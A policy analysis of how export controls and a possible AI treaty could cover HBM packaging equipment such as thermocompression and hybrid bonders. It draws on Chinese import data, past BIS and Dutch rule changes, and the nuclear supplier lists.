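China's imports of packaging equipment rose 4% to $3.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, an increase of about $142 million. If a thermocompression bonder used to make HBM costs a plausible $2 million, the increase would pay for about 71 of them.

In an earlier example, about 17 bonders were enough for a plant using 10,000 wafers a month for HBM, so 71 could handle around 42,000, which would be alarming. This calculation assumes that the whole increase came from one kind of machine. The table shows how much the result depends on that assumption and on the price.

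| Assumption | Machines |
|---|---|
| All thermocompression bonders, at $2 million each | 71 |
| All thermocompression bonders, at $1 million each | 142 |
| All thermocompression bonders, at $4 million each | 36 |
| Thermocompression bonders are 8% of the increase, at $2 million each | 6 |
| All wire bonders, at $100,000 each | 1,420 |

The 8% is roughly thermocompression bonders' share of worldwide back-end equipment sales, based on Yole Group's figures for 2025. The share in China could be higher or lower. The same figures make the first result, 71 extra bonders, seem unlikely. Worldwide bonder sales of $542 million would be about 270 machines at $2 million each, so 71 would be more than a quarter of everything sold that year, when SK hynix and Micron were also placing large orders.

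Even the estimate of six machines isn't a reliable count of HBM bonders, because some could have gone to companies packaging processors. The method also measures only the change in total imports. If China spent $200 million less on wire bonders and $200 million more on thermocompression bonders, the total would stay the same even though 100 more thermocompression bonders had entered the country.

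Dividing the value of imports by the number of machines gives an average price, which can help reveal a change in the mix of equipment. Suppose China imports 1,000 ordinary machines under code 8486.40.29 at an average of $200,000. Adding 20 thermocompression bonders at $2 million each would raise the average by 18%, to about $235,000. That increase would justify a closer look, although an 18% rise in the price of ordinary machines would produce the same average.

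Averages across the whole equipment heading are much less useful. Japan exported 3,334 chipmaking machines to China in April 2023 for about $696 million, according to Chen, a writer for the Chinese industry service JW Insights. The average of about $209,000 per machine is far below the price of most advanced front-end tools, so the count must include many small or simple machines.

### Other reasons why imports rise

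Ordinary growth is enough to explain China's 4% increase in packaging equipment imports, without stockpiling. Worldwide sales of assembly and packaging equipment rose 21% in 2025, according to the industry association SEMI, while sales of test equipment rose 55%. Yole Group now expects the back-end equipment market to reach $9.5 billion in 2026, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *AI reshapes back-end equipment*. Its previous forecast was $9.2 billion in 2030.

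China's packaging industry may have expanded despite the slow growth in imports, because Chinese factories also buy domestic machines, which do not appear in import data. The Korean press report describes an informal "50% rule" under which a Chinese chipmaker must buy one Chinese machine for every foreign one. If companies follow it even loosely, their packaging capacity could grow much faster than their imports.

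Foreign customers complicate the figures too. Tongfu's plant in Suzhou packages processors for AMD, and a bonder delivered there counts as a Chinese import just like one delivered to CXMT. Lotze (2024), an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, used more detailed records to divide American imports under heading 8486 among Intel, Micron, Texas Instruments and TSMC's Arizona plant. A similar breakdown for China would be far more useful than its national total.

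Some machines imported into China later leave the country. China exported $1.17 billion of goods under code 8486.40 in 2023, equal to about a third of its imports under that code. Many were probably Chinese-made, but some could have been foreign machines returned for repair or sent to another factory. China also re-imported about $244 million of chipmaking equipment that year. If a bonder is shipped from Japan through a distributor in Singapore, Japan and Singapore may both record an export, so adding their figures would count the machine twice.

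Price changes are easier to test. SemiAnalysis does this for memory by comparing the value of exports with their weight. In April 2026, South Korea's memory exports were worth more than three times as much as a year earlier, but the weight of memory that the main exporting countries shipped had barely changed, so higher prices caused most of the increase. The same test is possible for packaging equipment because Chinese customs records weight. The 93% increase in wire bonders is in the number of machines, so higher prices can't explain it.

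### What export licence codes could add

A tariff code identifies a broad type of product, while a licence code identifies the export rule the seller relied on. The licence code for License Exception HBM is C71, which the US filing system accepts only with entry 3A090.c, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*.

Bonders have no comparable code. An American company selling one to an ordinary Chinese buyer would normally use the general code for goods that need no licence. Since 2020, export filings for China must also give the ECCN of any listed item, even one controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. A filing for a thermocompression bonder would therefore probably include 3B991, but so would filings for many other kinds of machine.

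To tell bonders apart from those other machines, BIS would need a separate entry or reporting code for each kind of bonder. The Chinese government's *国家支持发展的重大技术装备和产品目录（2025年版）*, a list of equipment it supports through import-tax policy, already has separate items for hybrid bonders and for plating machines used in advanced packaging.

A reporting code would let officials count machines without making every seller wait for a licence. If exporters also gave the buyer's name and the machine's serial number, officials could tell a new bonder from one returning after repair. But the American government would learn little by acting alone, because most bonders are not shipped from the United States. Singapore, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Malaysia would have to collect the same information too. Outside researchers might still see only totals, since US law keeps individual export filings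 confidential.

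## Should a tool be defined by parameters or by name?

A separate reporting code for bonders would need a definition that tells them apart from other machines. The definition could set technical parameters, such as a placement accuracy of 2 micrometres or better. It could instead describe a purpose, for instance by covering bonders "specially designed" for stacking memory, or name particular models or makers.

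Parameters are the best starting point for bonders because they also apply to machines nobody has built yet. But they are easy to get wrong. BIS had to correct several of its own parameters in December 2024, and whether some of ASML's scanners needed a Dutch licence depended on a tenth of a nanometre. An entry for bonders should therefore combine parameters with an agreed list of models.

| Method | Clarity | Resistance to redesign | Durability | Ease of inspection |
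|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical parameters | Good, if the entry explains how to measure them | Weak near the threshold | Moderate, since ordinary tools improve too | Needs a test or a reliable data sheet |
| Design purpose | Poor for machines with several uses | Good | Good | Needs evidence of what the maker intended |
| Named models | Very good | Poor, since a new name may be enough | Poor | Needs only the nameplate |

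### Purpose and names

A purpose test seems hard to evade by changing a machine's performance, because it would still cover a slightly slower memory bonder. But it is difficult to show what a machine is for. Kulicke & Soffa offers memory makers a bonding platform that its customers already use for logic chips. The toolmaker MRSI launched a bonder for both attaching power chips and thermocompression bonding, according to a notice published by SEMI. A maker can also rewrite its description of a machine without changing the machine. Nuclear suppliers use a similar test, "especially designed or prepared", for much of their list.

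In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped one test based on a tool's purpose. Since 2023, its control on helping Chinese companies build chipmaking machines had applied only to "front-end" equipment. BIS removed that condition so that exporters would no longer have to work out which kind of machine a customer was developing, and because it worried that parts supposedly meant for a back-end machine would end up in a front-end one. The control can now cover American components for a Chinese packaging tool, if the tool fits one of the entries listed in the control.

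Listing tools by name avoids these arguments. A customs officer can read a nameplate without test equipment, and a seller knows at once whether it needs a licence. But a maker can change a machine slightly and give it a new model number that isn't on the list. An entry that named makers would cover new models, but it would miss companies that entered the market later and would also restrict the named makers' ordinary products. Besi, for example, sells several kinds of die-attach machine besides hybrid bonders.

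### The parameters BIS had to correct

The clearest mistake was paragraph d.11 of entry 3B001, on deposition tools. BIS deleted it because its parameters did not cover the machines it was meant to control. Three other paragraphs did cover them, so few machines probably escaped control. But exporters had to check their products against a useless description for about a year.

Paragraphs d.4 and d.12 covered certain deposition tools only if the tools kept wafers in an inert environment or a vacuum of 0.01 pascals or less (about a ten-millionth of normal air pressure) between steps. Pressure during transfer varies even between systems that deposit the same film, so BIS removed the condition to make the entries depend on performance. For the same reason, it dropped a condition on the atmosphere inside machines that grow silicon crystal layers.

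A good parameter describes what a machine does to a wafer or die. If it describes how the machine works, a maker may build the machine differently to avoid the control. BIS had to add entries for machines that achieve a similar result by another method. The 2023 list covered tools that deposit a particular kind of insulating film directly, and the 2024 list added tools whose film gets the required properties only after curing with ultraviolet light.

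But even an accurate description of a machine's performance may not show how a buyer will use it. BIS moved some etching, annealing and cleaning tools from 3B001 to 3B993 because factories had long used them for ordinary chips as well. The old parameters described these tools correctly but could not distinguish a plant making advanced chips from one making older chips, so BIS made the licence requirement depend more on the buyer.

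BIS also used 3B993 to control machines that had fallen just outside the stricter 3B001 limits. For example, 3B001 covers etchers with gas valves of 300 milliseconds and 20 temperature elements, so an etcher with 400-millisecond valves and 15 elements is outside it. The new paragraph in 3B993 sets the limits at 500 milliseconds and 10 elements, so it can cover that etcher. A toolmaker gains less from making a machine slightly worse if the weaker version is still subject to a milder control.

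### How overlay decided which scanners needed a licence

ASML's immersion scanners show how a parameter works when one company makes most of the machines. The first Dutch rule, in Staatscourant (2023), covered scanners with a resolution of 45 nanometres or less and a "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nanometres or less, which measures how closely a scanner aligns a new pattern with one it printed itself. Overlay matters because chipmakers without extreme ultraviolet machines print their finest patterns in several passes, which have to line up.

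Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer* reports that overlay error fell from 3 nanometres in the NXT:1950i to 1 nanometre in the NXT:2050i. The table's other figures come from ASML's product pages, except the range for the NXT:1970i, which follows from how the Dutch rules treat that machine.

| Scanner | Overlay (nm) | Dutch licence from September 2023? | From September 2024? |
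|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1950i | 3 | No | No |
| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 or less | No | No |
| NXT:1970i | Above 1.50, up to 2.40 | No | Yes |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 or less | No | Yes |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| NXT:2050i | 1 | Yes | Yes |

In October 2023 the United States extended its own control to the middle of this range, from above 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres. ASML then faced separate Dutch and American licensing requirements, according to *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters report reposted by XM. The US restriction on these scanners applied only to a limited number of advanced plants, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

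The Dutch government adopted the same range in Staatscourant (2024). ASML explained in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that it would now apply to the Dutch government for licenses to export the 1970i and 1980i. Neither government had named a model, but ASML translated the parameters into model names that its customers could understand.

The NXT:1980Di also shows that one machine can have two overlay figures. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* specifies 1.6 nanometres or less, just outside the 2023 limit. When the scanner first shipped, ASML (2015) announced that it had demonstrated 1.2 nanometres, well within the limit. The Dutch text refers to a "maximum" value, so the 1.6 figure is probably the right one to use. But that lets the maker influence a machine's status by choosing how much performance to guarantee. There is no sign that ASML chose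 1.6 for this reason.

Whether a tool falls under a parameter limit also depends on the test conditions. Raaijmakers describes how ASML prints 49 marks in an exposure field, repeats them in the next layer and compares their positions. The best wafers from the NXT:2050i had maximum errors of 0.7 to 0.8 nanometres, better than the machine's usual figure. Errors are larger when a second scanner prints the next layer. ASML gives 2.5 nanometres for the NXT:1980Di in that case, so a rule with the same 2.40-nanometre limit but a two-scanner test would not have covered it.

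ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* lists the same resolution as the NXT:1980Di and an overlay of 2.5 nanometres or less, which puts it outside the Dutch entry by 0.1 nanometres. The MATCH Act substitute in the US House of Representatives would cover scanners that meet the description in 3B993.f.1, disregarding the paragraph with the overlay limits. The NXT:1965Ci would then count as a key tool. Removing a parameter makes an entry harder to evade, but the entry then covers more machines that make ordinary chips.

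### A draft entry for thermocompression bonders

A drafter trying to cover only the most precise bonders might begin by specifying a placement accuracy of 1 micrometre or better and a bond force of at least 100 newtons. Both thresholds seem reasonable for a machine that has to press thousands of tiny bumps into place. The table compares this draft and a longer second one with two real machines. The machines' figures come from Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* and the University of Leeds' *Packaging and bonding*.

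| Parameter | First draft | Second draft | Besi 8800 TC advanced | Fineplacer lambda 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement accuracy | 1 µm or better | 2 µm or better | 2 µm | 0.5 µm |
| Maximum bond force | At least 100 N | At least 100 N | 250 N | 400 N |
| Heating rate of the bond head | No test | At least 100 °C per second | 200 °C per second | – |
| Die size | No test | Can bond dies 10 mm wide | 2 to 16 mm | 0.03 to 20 mm |
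| Output | No test | At least 500 dies an hour | Up to 1,000 dies an hour | Semi-automatic |

The first draft wrongly excludes the Besi machine, which the company sells for stacking memory and for chips with through-silicon vias. It also wrongly covers the Fineplacer, a semi-automatic bonder in a university cleanroom. The Fineplacer is more accurate, presses harder and accepts larger dies, but it can't stack memory at industrial speed.

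The second draft covers the Besi bonder and almost certainly leaves out the Fineplacer. Heating rate helps distinguish the two kinds of machine because a production bonder has to heat and cool its head for every die. The Besi machine has two heads, so at 1,000 dies an hour each head has 7.2 seconds per die. If the temperature has to rise by 200 °C, heating takes 1 second and cooling, at 100 °C per second, takes 2, which leaves 4.2 seconds for everything else.

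Laboratory equipment usually heats more slowly. Stanford University's *Operating instructions finetech bonder* gives a maximum heating rate of 20 °C per second for the plate under the chip. At that rate, a bond head would take 10 seconds to warm by 200 °C, longer than the Besi machine takes for the whole bond. *High productivity thermo compression flip chip bonding*, a paper about a Kulicke & Soffa machine, attributes an output of 1,000 to 2,000 dies an hour partly to very fast heating and cooling. A maker could not easily reduce the heating rate without making the machine less useful.

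Force is a less informative parameter, but it excludes some small machines. NIST's *NanoFab Tool* describes a bonder in a US government laboratory that places dies to within 1 micrometre but presses with at most 400 grams, or about 4 newtons.

The second draft could still miss bonders built only to fix dies in place before they go into an oven, as in SK hynix's method for 12-high stacks, because they might not heat at 100 °C per second. The entry would need a separate paragraph, without the heating test, to cover them. The draft would also cover fast bonders for processors, because it doesn't distinguish a memory die from a logic die of the same size.

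The output limit has the same weakness as the etch-rate limit for through-silicon vias, since a factory can replace one fast machine with several slow ones. Two bonders that each place 450 dies an hour would nearly match one of Besi's. Setting the limit well below normal production speed makes this more expensive. With a limit of 100 dies an hour, a factory would need more than ten uncontrolled bonders to replace one Besi machine.

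The entry would also have to state how to measure accuracy. Besi gives its figure at "3 sigma", which means about 99.7% of dies land within 2 micrometres of the target. At one sigma, which covers about 68% of dies, the same machine's accuracy would be roughly 0.7 micrometres.

### A draft entry for hybrid bonders

Hybrid bonding needs much greater accuracy because there is no solder to make up for small errors. If the copper pads are 2 micrometres wide, an error of 0.2 micrometres to one side leaves nine-tenths of each pair of pads in contact, while an error of 2 micrometres, which the second thermocompression draft allows, leaves no contact at all.

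An illustrative entry might cover equipment that places dies for direct bonding of copper and insulator, with all of these properties:

1. a placement accuracy of 0.2 micrometres or better, at three sigma;
2. the ability to bond dies 10 millimetres wide;
3. an output of at least 500 dies an hour.

Force and heating rate are poor tests here, because a hybrid bonder doesn't need to press hard or heat the dies quickly.

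The accuracy limit is difficult to set. A limit of 0.5 micrometres would include the Fineplacer at Leeds and the machine in Finetech's *Advanced Sub-Micron Bonder* (2022), which places dies to within 0.3 micrometres. Finetech sells the second machine for both prototyping and production, and it can bond with glue, solder, ultrasound or thermocompression. A limit of 0.2 micrometres would exclude both, the second by only 0.1 micrometres. A test for a clean working environment would not help much, because Finetech advertises cleanroom quality too, so the output limit is still needed.

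A test of die size or dies per hour would miss hybrid bonders that join two whole wafers, because they do not handle separate dies. The manufacturer cuts the joined wafers into stacks afterwards. These bonders need their own paragraph in the control list, based on how accurately they align the wafers.

### When an upgrade changes a tool's status

A bonder may begin to meet a control entry's parameters only after it reaches the customer. The Stanford machine has interchangeable force modules, one for up to 20 newtons and another for up to 100. If an entry set the limit at 100 newtons, swapping the module would change whether the machine met it. Finetech's *FINEPLACER femto pro* (2025) says customers can retrofit the machine in the field throughout its service life. Makers may also add features after an entry is written. Besi's *9800 TC next* lists a 35-millimetre heater and plans for a 70-millimetre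 one.

A toolmaker could use software to limit the Besi 8800 to 490 dies an hour and sell it outside the scope of the second draft. A licence key could later restore the full 1,000 without a new part, and an inspector looking at the machine would see no difference.

BIS has recognised this problem but not fully solved it. Its December 2024 controls on licence keys exclude those that unlock dormant functions in a working machine. BIS acknowledged that unlocking such functions can turn an uncontrolled item into a controlled one, but it kept its existing policies, which vary by type of product, and asked for public comments.

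A bonder entry could avoid much of the problem by applying its threshold to the best performance the hardware can reach with any setting or option the maker offers. The Besi bonder would then be covered whatever its software limit. BIS did something similar for inspection tools in an entry that requires a wavelength below 400 nanometres. BIS explained that a tool qualifies if a user can tune it below 400, even if it also works above that.

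New parts are harder to cover, because a maker may not have designed them when it sold the machine. Force modules, heaters and software that raise a bonder above the threshold would need their own entry. One precedent is 3B993, which covers equipment designed to make certain scanners more productive, and BIS also controls software designed to do the same. The MATCH Act substitute goes further by counting software and firmware updates as servicing, and servicing at key Chinese plants would need a licence.

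Third parties can also modify machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now warns companies to investigate if a customer asks them to service a tool that someone has altered for more advanced work. In 2023 BIS noted that toolmakers typically have staff at the customer's site, who might notice such a change. But a factory that maintains its own bonders, or buys them second-hand, could avoid both checks.

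### Combining parameters with a list of models

A mixed entry would keep the parameters as the legal test and add a list of models that governments presume to meet it. The list for thermocompression bonders would include the Besi 8800. A seller would need a licence for it unless the maker could show, under agreed test conditions, that no available setting or upgrade brought it within the parameters. An unlisted machine would still need a licence if it met the parameters, so renaming a bonder would not exempt it. Customs officers would also have model names to look for.

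Governments could also use the parameters to settle disputes about the list. An inspector can measure force with a load cell and heating rate with a temperature sensor. Besi already offers a portable sensor for use on different bonders, although an inspector should bring an independent one. Checking placement accuracy takes more work, because someone has to bond a series of test dies and measure the errors.

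Makers would have to report new models and major upgrades before selling them. Officials could quickly add a model to the list, without rewriting the entry, if it met the existing parameters. Changing the parameters should take longer, because it affects every maker and may extend the controls to ordinary tools.

A yearly review seems about right for the parameters. BIS left d.11 in place for about a year but first corrected the DRAM thresholds after only six weeks. The Dutch government used its September 2024 revision partly to clarify existing wording for officials and companies, then made further technical changes four months later in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). The MATCH Act substitute would require an annual review of key tools, with reasons for each finding.

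Reviewers would need to check whether the rule covered too many tools or too few. If cheap laboratory bonders became fast enough to meet the output test, reviewers might add another parameter or require only reporting for some machines. If makers began selling many bonders with an accuracy of 2.1 micrometres, reviewers could add a second tier for machines between 2 and 4 micrometres. Sellers of those machines might only have to report each sale, which would show whether factories were buying the less accurate bonders to make HBM.

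## What do the nuclear supplier lists offer as a model?

Governments that export nuclear technology keep two control lists, one for equipment made for nuclear work and one for ordinary industrial machines that could help a weapons programme. Many states also report exports of equipment on the first list to international inspectors, who can ask the importing country to confirm them. An AI treaty could copy much of this system for HBM and packaging tools, but bonders do not fit neatly on either kind of list, and there is no inspectorate for AI hardware.

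### Equipment made for nuclear work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. Its parties may supply certain goods to countries without nuclear weapons only under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which consist of accounting and inspections. These goods include equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium.

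The treaty does not define that phrase. Fifteen supplier countries, chaired by Claude Zangger of Switzerland, met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on its meaning, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Their list became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards.

India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including France, which had not joined the NPT, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's own trigger list, published in 1978, is now Part 1 of the IAEA document INFCIRC/254. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) describes the group's history and methods.

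One entry covers rotor tubes for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the wall. To be listed, a tube must have walls no more than 12 millimetres thick and a diameter of 75 to 650 millimetres, and be made of a material that is very strong for its weight. It must also be especially designed or prepared for a centrifuge, so a similar tube made for another product is not on the list.

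This purpose test works fairly well because hardly anyone outside uranium enrichment needs a centrifuge rotor. Even so, the suppliers have spent fifty years clarifying it. The Zangger Committee added detail on centrifuges in 1984, greatly expanded the enrichment section in 1994, and last amended its list in November 2025.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) require the buyer's government to formally promise not to use a listed item for a nuclear explosive. Since 1992, a country without nuclear weapons has also had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not just on the plant receiving the equipment. It needs the supplier's consent to pass on the most sensitive items.

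### Iraq and the dual-use list

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, but inspectors uncovered a secret enrichment programme there after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had bought much of the programme's equipment from Western companies, including flow-forming machines from Germany. These machines use rollers to press a spinning piece of metal into a thin, seamless tube. Aerospace companies use them for ordinary work, but Iraq wanted them to make centrifuge rotors.

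The trigger list did not cover such machines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's account describes a country, without naming Iraq, that bought unlisted dual-use items and used them to build items on the trigger list. The group had not been active since 1978.

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a second list, for dual-use equipment, which became Part 2 of INFCIRC/254. The second list initially had about 65 items, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification.

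Frequency changers show how this list works. They convert mains electricity to another frequency so that a motor can run at a different speed. A simple two-pole motor turns 50 times a second on a 50-hertz supply, or 3,000 times a minute. At 600 hertz it turns 36,000 times a minute, which is useful for a centrifuge but also for a high-speed machine tool. The entry covers frequency changers that have all of these properties:

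1. a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes;
2. an operating frequency of 600 hertz or more;
3. frequency control better than 0.2%.

The nuclear suppliers' dual-use list covers frequency changers that meet limits of 600 hertz and 0.2%, whatever their maker intended. The trigger list has an entry with the same limits, but it covers only frequency changers especially designed or prepared for centrifuges. Two devices with the same performance can therefore face different export conditions.

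The dual-use list also covers software and keys that unlock a frequency changer's performance so that it exceeds the control limits. A similar entry for bonders would address machines that their makers have slowed down in software, a problem BIS has not fully solved.

| | Trigger list | Dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Especially designed or prepared for nuclear use | Technical parameters |
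| Example | Centrifuge rotor tube | Frequency changer |
| Nature of the list | Illustrative, with notes to help governments interpret it | Definitive and narrowly worded |
| Main condition of supply | Safeguards on all the recipient's nuclear activities | A national licence, after checks on the user and use |
| Do states report exports to the IAEA? | Yes, for most equipment, under an Additional Protocol | Not under that protocol |

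The Nuclear Suppliers Group limits its dual-use list to items that are "significant" and "controllable". This would also be a good test for chip-packaging equipment. A moulding press, for example, is necessary for HBM but so common that controlling it would achieve little.

### Keeping the lists up to date

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments and decides by consensus. It has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records, and a group of technical experts advises on which control-list entries are out of date.

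Large revisions are slow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began a full review of both lists in 2010 and finished it in 2013, with 54 amendments. It posts smaller changes on its website every year, and the IAEA publishes a consolidated text every three years, most recently on 21 April 2026. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) says each government chooses whether to act on the yearly notice or wait for the IAEA's text.

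Changes can take even longer to reach national law. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes* describes an American rule that adopted changes the group had agreed in June 2019 and June 2022. The 2019 changes had therefore waited at least three years, by which time an entry for chip bonders could be out of date.

Two other measures support the lists. In 2004 the group added a catch-all rule for unlisted items that may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. Members also tell one another when they refuse to license a dual-use export, and any member that later receives an application for the same kind of item must consult the government that refused before approving it.

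Refusal notices would be valuable for bonders because each supplier country fears that its rivals will take any sale it turns down. If South Korea refused to let Hanmi sell to a Chinese plant, Singapore would have to consult South Korea before letting ASMPT make the sale. Singapore could still approve the sale, because each member of the nuclear group makes its own licensing decisions.

### How reporting turns a list into verification

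A supplier list by itself is only an agreement between exporters. The Additional Protocol made export information part of the inspection system. The IAEA's board approved it as a model in 1997, partly in response to Iraq's secret nuclear program. A country that accepts it must report its exports of specified equipment, such as centrifuge rotors, every quarter, including the type of item, quantity, date and intended place of use.

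The IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm the information. If the exporter reports 100 rotors and the importer confirms 90, inspectors know that either the records are wrong or ten rotors are missing. They can compare the answer with the importer's other declarations and ask to visit the site. Importers have to confirm only the shipments the IAEA asks about.

Confirming an export can take almost seven months. A state has 60 days after the end of a quarter to report its exports, so it may not report one made on 1 January until 30 May. If the IAEA then immediately asks the importer to confirm it, the answer is due near the end of July.

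The protocol also covers some domestic production. A country must declare where it makes centrifuge rotors and on what scale, even if it never exports one. Without this requirement, a country could avoid scrutiny by making its own equipment.

The protocol's equipment list follows the suppliers' trigger list of the mid-1990s, which covered rotors only up to 400 millimetres across. The suppliers later raised their limit to 650 millimetres, but the protocol's list does not seem to have changed. A supplier would have to apply the full conditions to a 500-millimetre rotor, but the protocol would not require its government to report the export. The IAEA's board can amend the list, and amendments take effect four months later, so the lack of a procedure does not explain the delay.

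Countries can accept different versions of the protocol. India, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, agreed to only some of the model protocol's provisions, including some on submitting information and on inspectors' visas, as its draft in IAEA (2009) shows.

### Do proposals for AI agreements mention packaging?

Proposals for AI treaties already borrow from the nuclear system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Belfield's proposal for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. Other proposals include registers of AI chips and limits on how much computation a chip can perform.

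Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals. The measures closest to a packaging list are these:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 of 8 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 of 8 |
| Inspections of chip factories | 3 of 8 |
| Export controls on equipment for chip factories | 2 of 8 |

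None of the categories is specifically about HBM or packaging tools. The proposals may still cover them, since the comparison groups similar measures together and a detailed proposal could mention bonders under chipmaking equipment, but packaging is not a main concern.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. They consider this feasible partly because TSMC dominates advanced packaging and only three companies make HBM. As a last resort, the parties could halt production at the few plants involved.

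They also suggest tracking chipmaking equipment, which would help if breaking the agreement came to require less computing power and smaller secret factories became useful. A list of packaging equipment could help with part of this tracking. It would be most useful for making sure new chips are registered, and much less useful for finding existing chips or checking how people use registered ones.

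### What could a packaging version contain?

HBM is the closest equivalent to nuclear material, because inspectors can count it. Bonders are like centrifuges, because they turn something less useful into the controlled product. Grinders are more like flow-forming machines, because both are needed at an earlier step but have many other customers.

A first version might treat them as follows:

| Treatment | Possible items |
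|---|---|
| Export triggers monitoring of the receiving plant | HBM stacks; production thermocompression bonders; hybrid bonders |
| Export requires a report | Temporary bonders and debonders; etchers for cutting and exposing vias; grinders for very thin wafers; testers for HBM |
| No routine duty, but a catch-all applies | Saws, moulding presses, plating tools |

Suppose Hanmi sold ten bonders to a memory plant in China. The Chinese government would first agree to declare the plant's output of HBM and let inspectors check it. Hanmi would report the model, serial numbers and destination to the South Korean trade ministry, which would forward them to a treaty office. China would confirm that the bonders had arrived, and the office would compare the two accounts.

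Companies should report through their national governments, which they already deal with and which can punish false statements. The United States collects reports this way from nuclear sites, some of which must send their Additional Protocol forms to BIS. The treaty office would have to publish only totals and keep customers' names confidential, as the Zangger Committee does with its members' yearly returns on nuclear exports.

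Reporting would have to be faster than under the Additional Protocol. Weapons programmes need thousands of centrifuges, so one missing centrifuge matters little. But at 400 dies an hour for 600 hours a month, one bonder could place enough dies for 30,000 eight-layer stacks. If 70% worked, that would be 21,000 stacks a month, enough for about 2,600 accelerators with eight stacks each. If the buyer took two months to install a missing bonder and the loss was discovered after seven, the bonder could have produced 105,000 working stacks by then. Notice before shipment and confirmation within a few weeks of arrival would be much safer.

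The treaty should also require consent before anyone resells a listed bonder, as the nuclear suppliers do for their most sensitive goods. If inspectors can no longer work in a country, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* provide for other verification measures or, failing that, the return of the equipment. A government would probably refuse to return its bonders, but the maker could stop servicing them.

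### Where the comparison breaks down

Bonders fit awkwardly into the nuclear system because they would need the trigger list's strict conditions but lack the clear purpose of the items on it. The same machine can bond memory or ordinary processors, so the treaty would have to define bonders by technical parameters, as the dual-use list does, even though this would also cover some ordinary production.

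That seems tolerable for bonders. Worldwide sales are about five a week, based on the earlier estimate of about 270 thermocompression bonders a year. Even if sales were several times higher, a small office could handle the reports. A company making ordinary processors could declare that its bonders do not stack memory and accept an occasional visit. For grinders, the treaty should require only reports. Even this would go further than the Additional Protocol, which doesn't cover exports of the frequency changers on the dual-use list.

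Packaging technology also changes faster than centrifuge technology, so a treaty could not leave its list unchanged for decades, as the Additional Protocol apparently has. It would need to let technical experts add models to the list within weeks and let governments object afterwards.

The lack of an inspectorate is more serious. The IAEA was more than a decade old when the NPT took effect. Comparing export reports requires only an office with good records, so the parties could begin before they had inspectors. But matching reports prove little if the exporter and importer agree on a false story, or if someone moves a bonder to another building after it arrives. The reports also don't cover bonders that a Chinese company makes and sells at home. The treaty would have to require declarations of domestic production, as the Additional Protocol does for rotors, and eventually someone would have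 to check them.

A packaging list could start sooner than many other proposed methods of verification because it would use serial numbers, customs filings and site visits, which already exist. By comparison, Ansari cites an estimate that hardware for measuring a chip's computation would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. But a packaging list would count only the parts and equipment used to make accelerators, without showing how the accelerators were used. A centrifuge rotor in an undeclared plant suggests a violation, while HBM is equally useful for permitted and forbidden AI training.

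The last difference is that the nuclear groups include both China and Russia, while the countries that restrict chipmaking equipment have coordinated without China and largely because of it. The Zangger Committee lists both among its 39 members, and by 2006 China was among the governments named for the trigger list in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The nuclear groups still agreed on technical changes in 2025, when deep disagreements had largely paralysed the Wassenaar Arrangement. Rivals can evidently maintain a shared list when none of them wants the listed goods to spread.

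China has no interest in a list designed to keep its own companies from making HBM. Countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group have long complained about rules its members wrote without them, and China could make the same complaint about chip controls. It would have more reason to join if every party, including the United States and South Korea, had to declare its bonders and HBM, and if declared plants could buy equipment without a presumption of denial. The United States would have to give up part of its current policy to allow this. A treaty could make China's production visible, but probably not while the same list was used to prevent that production.
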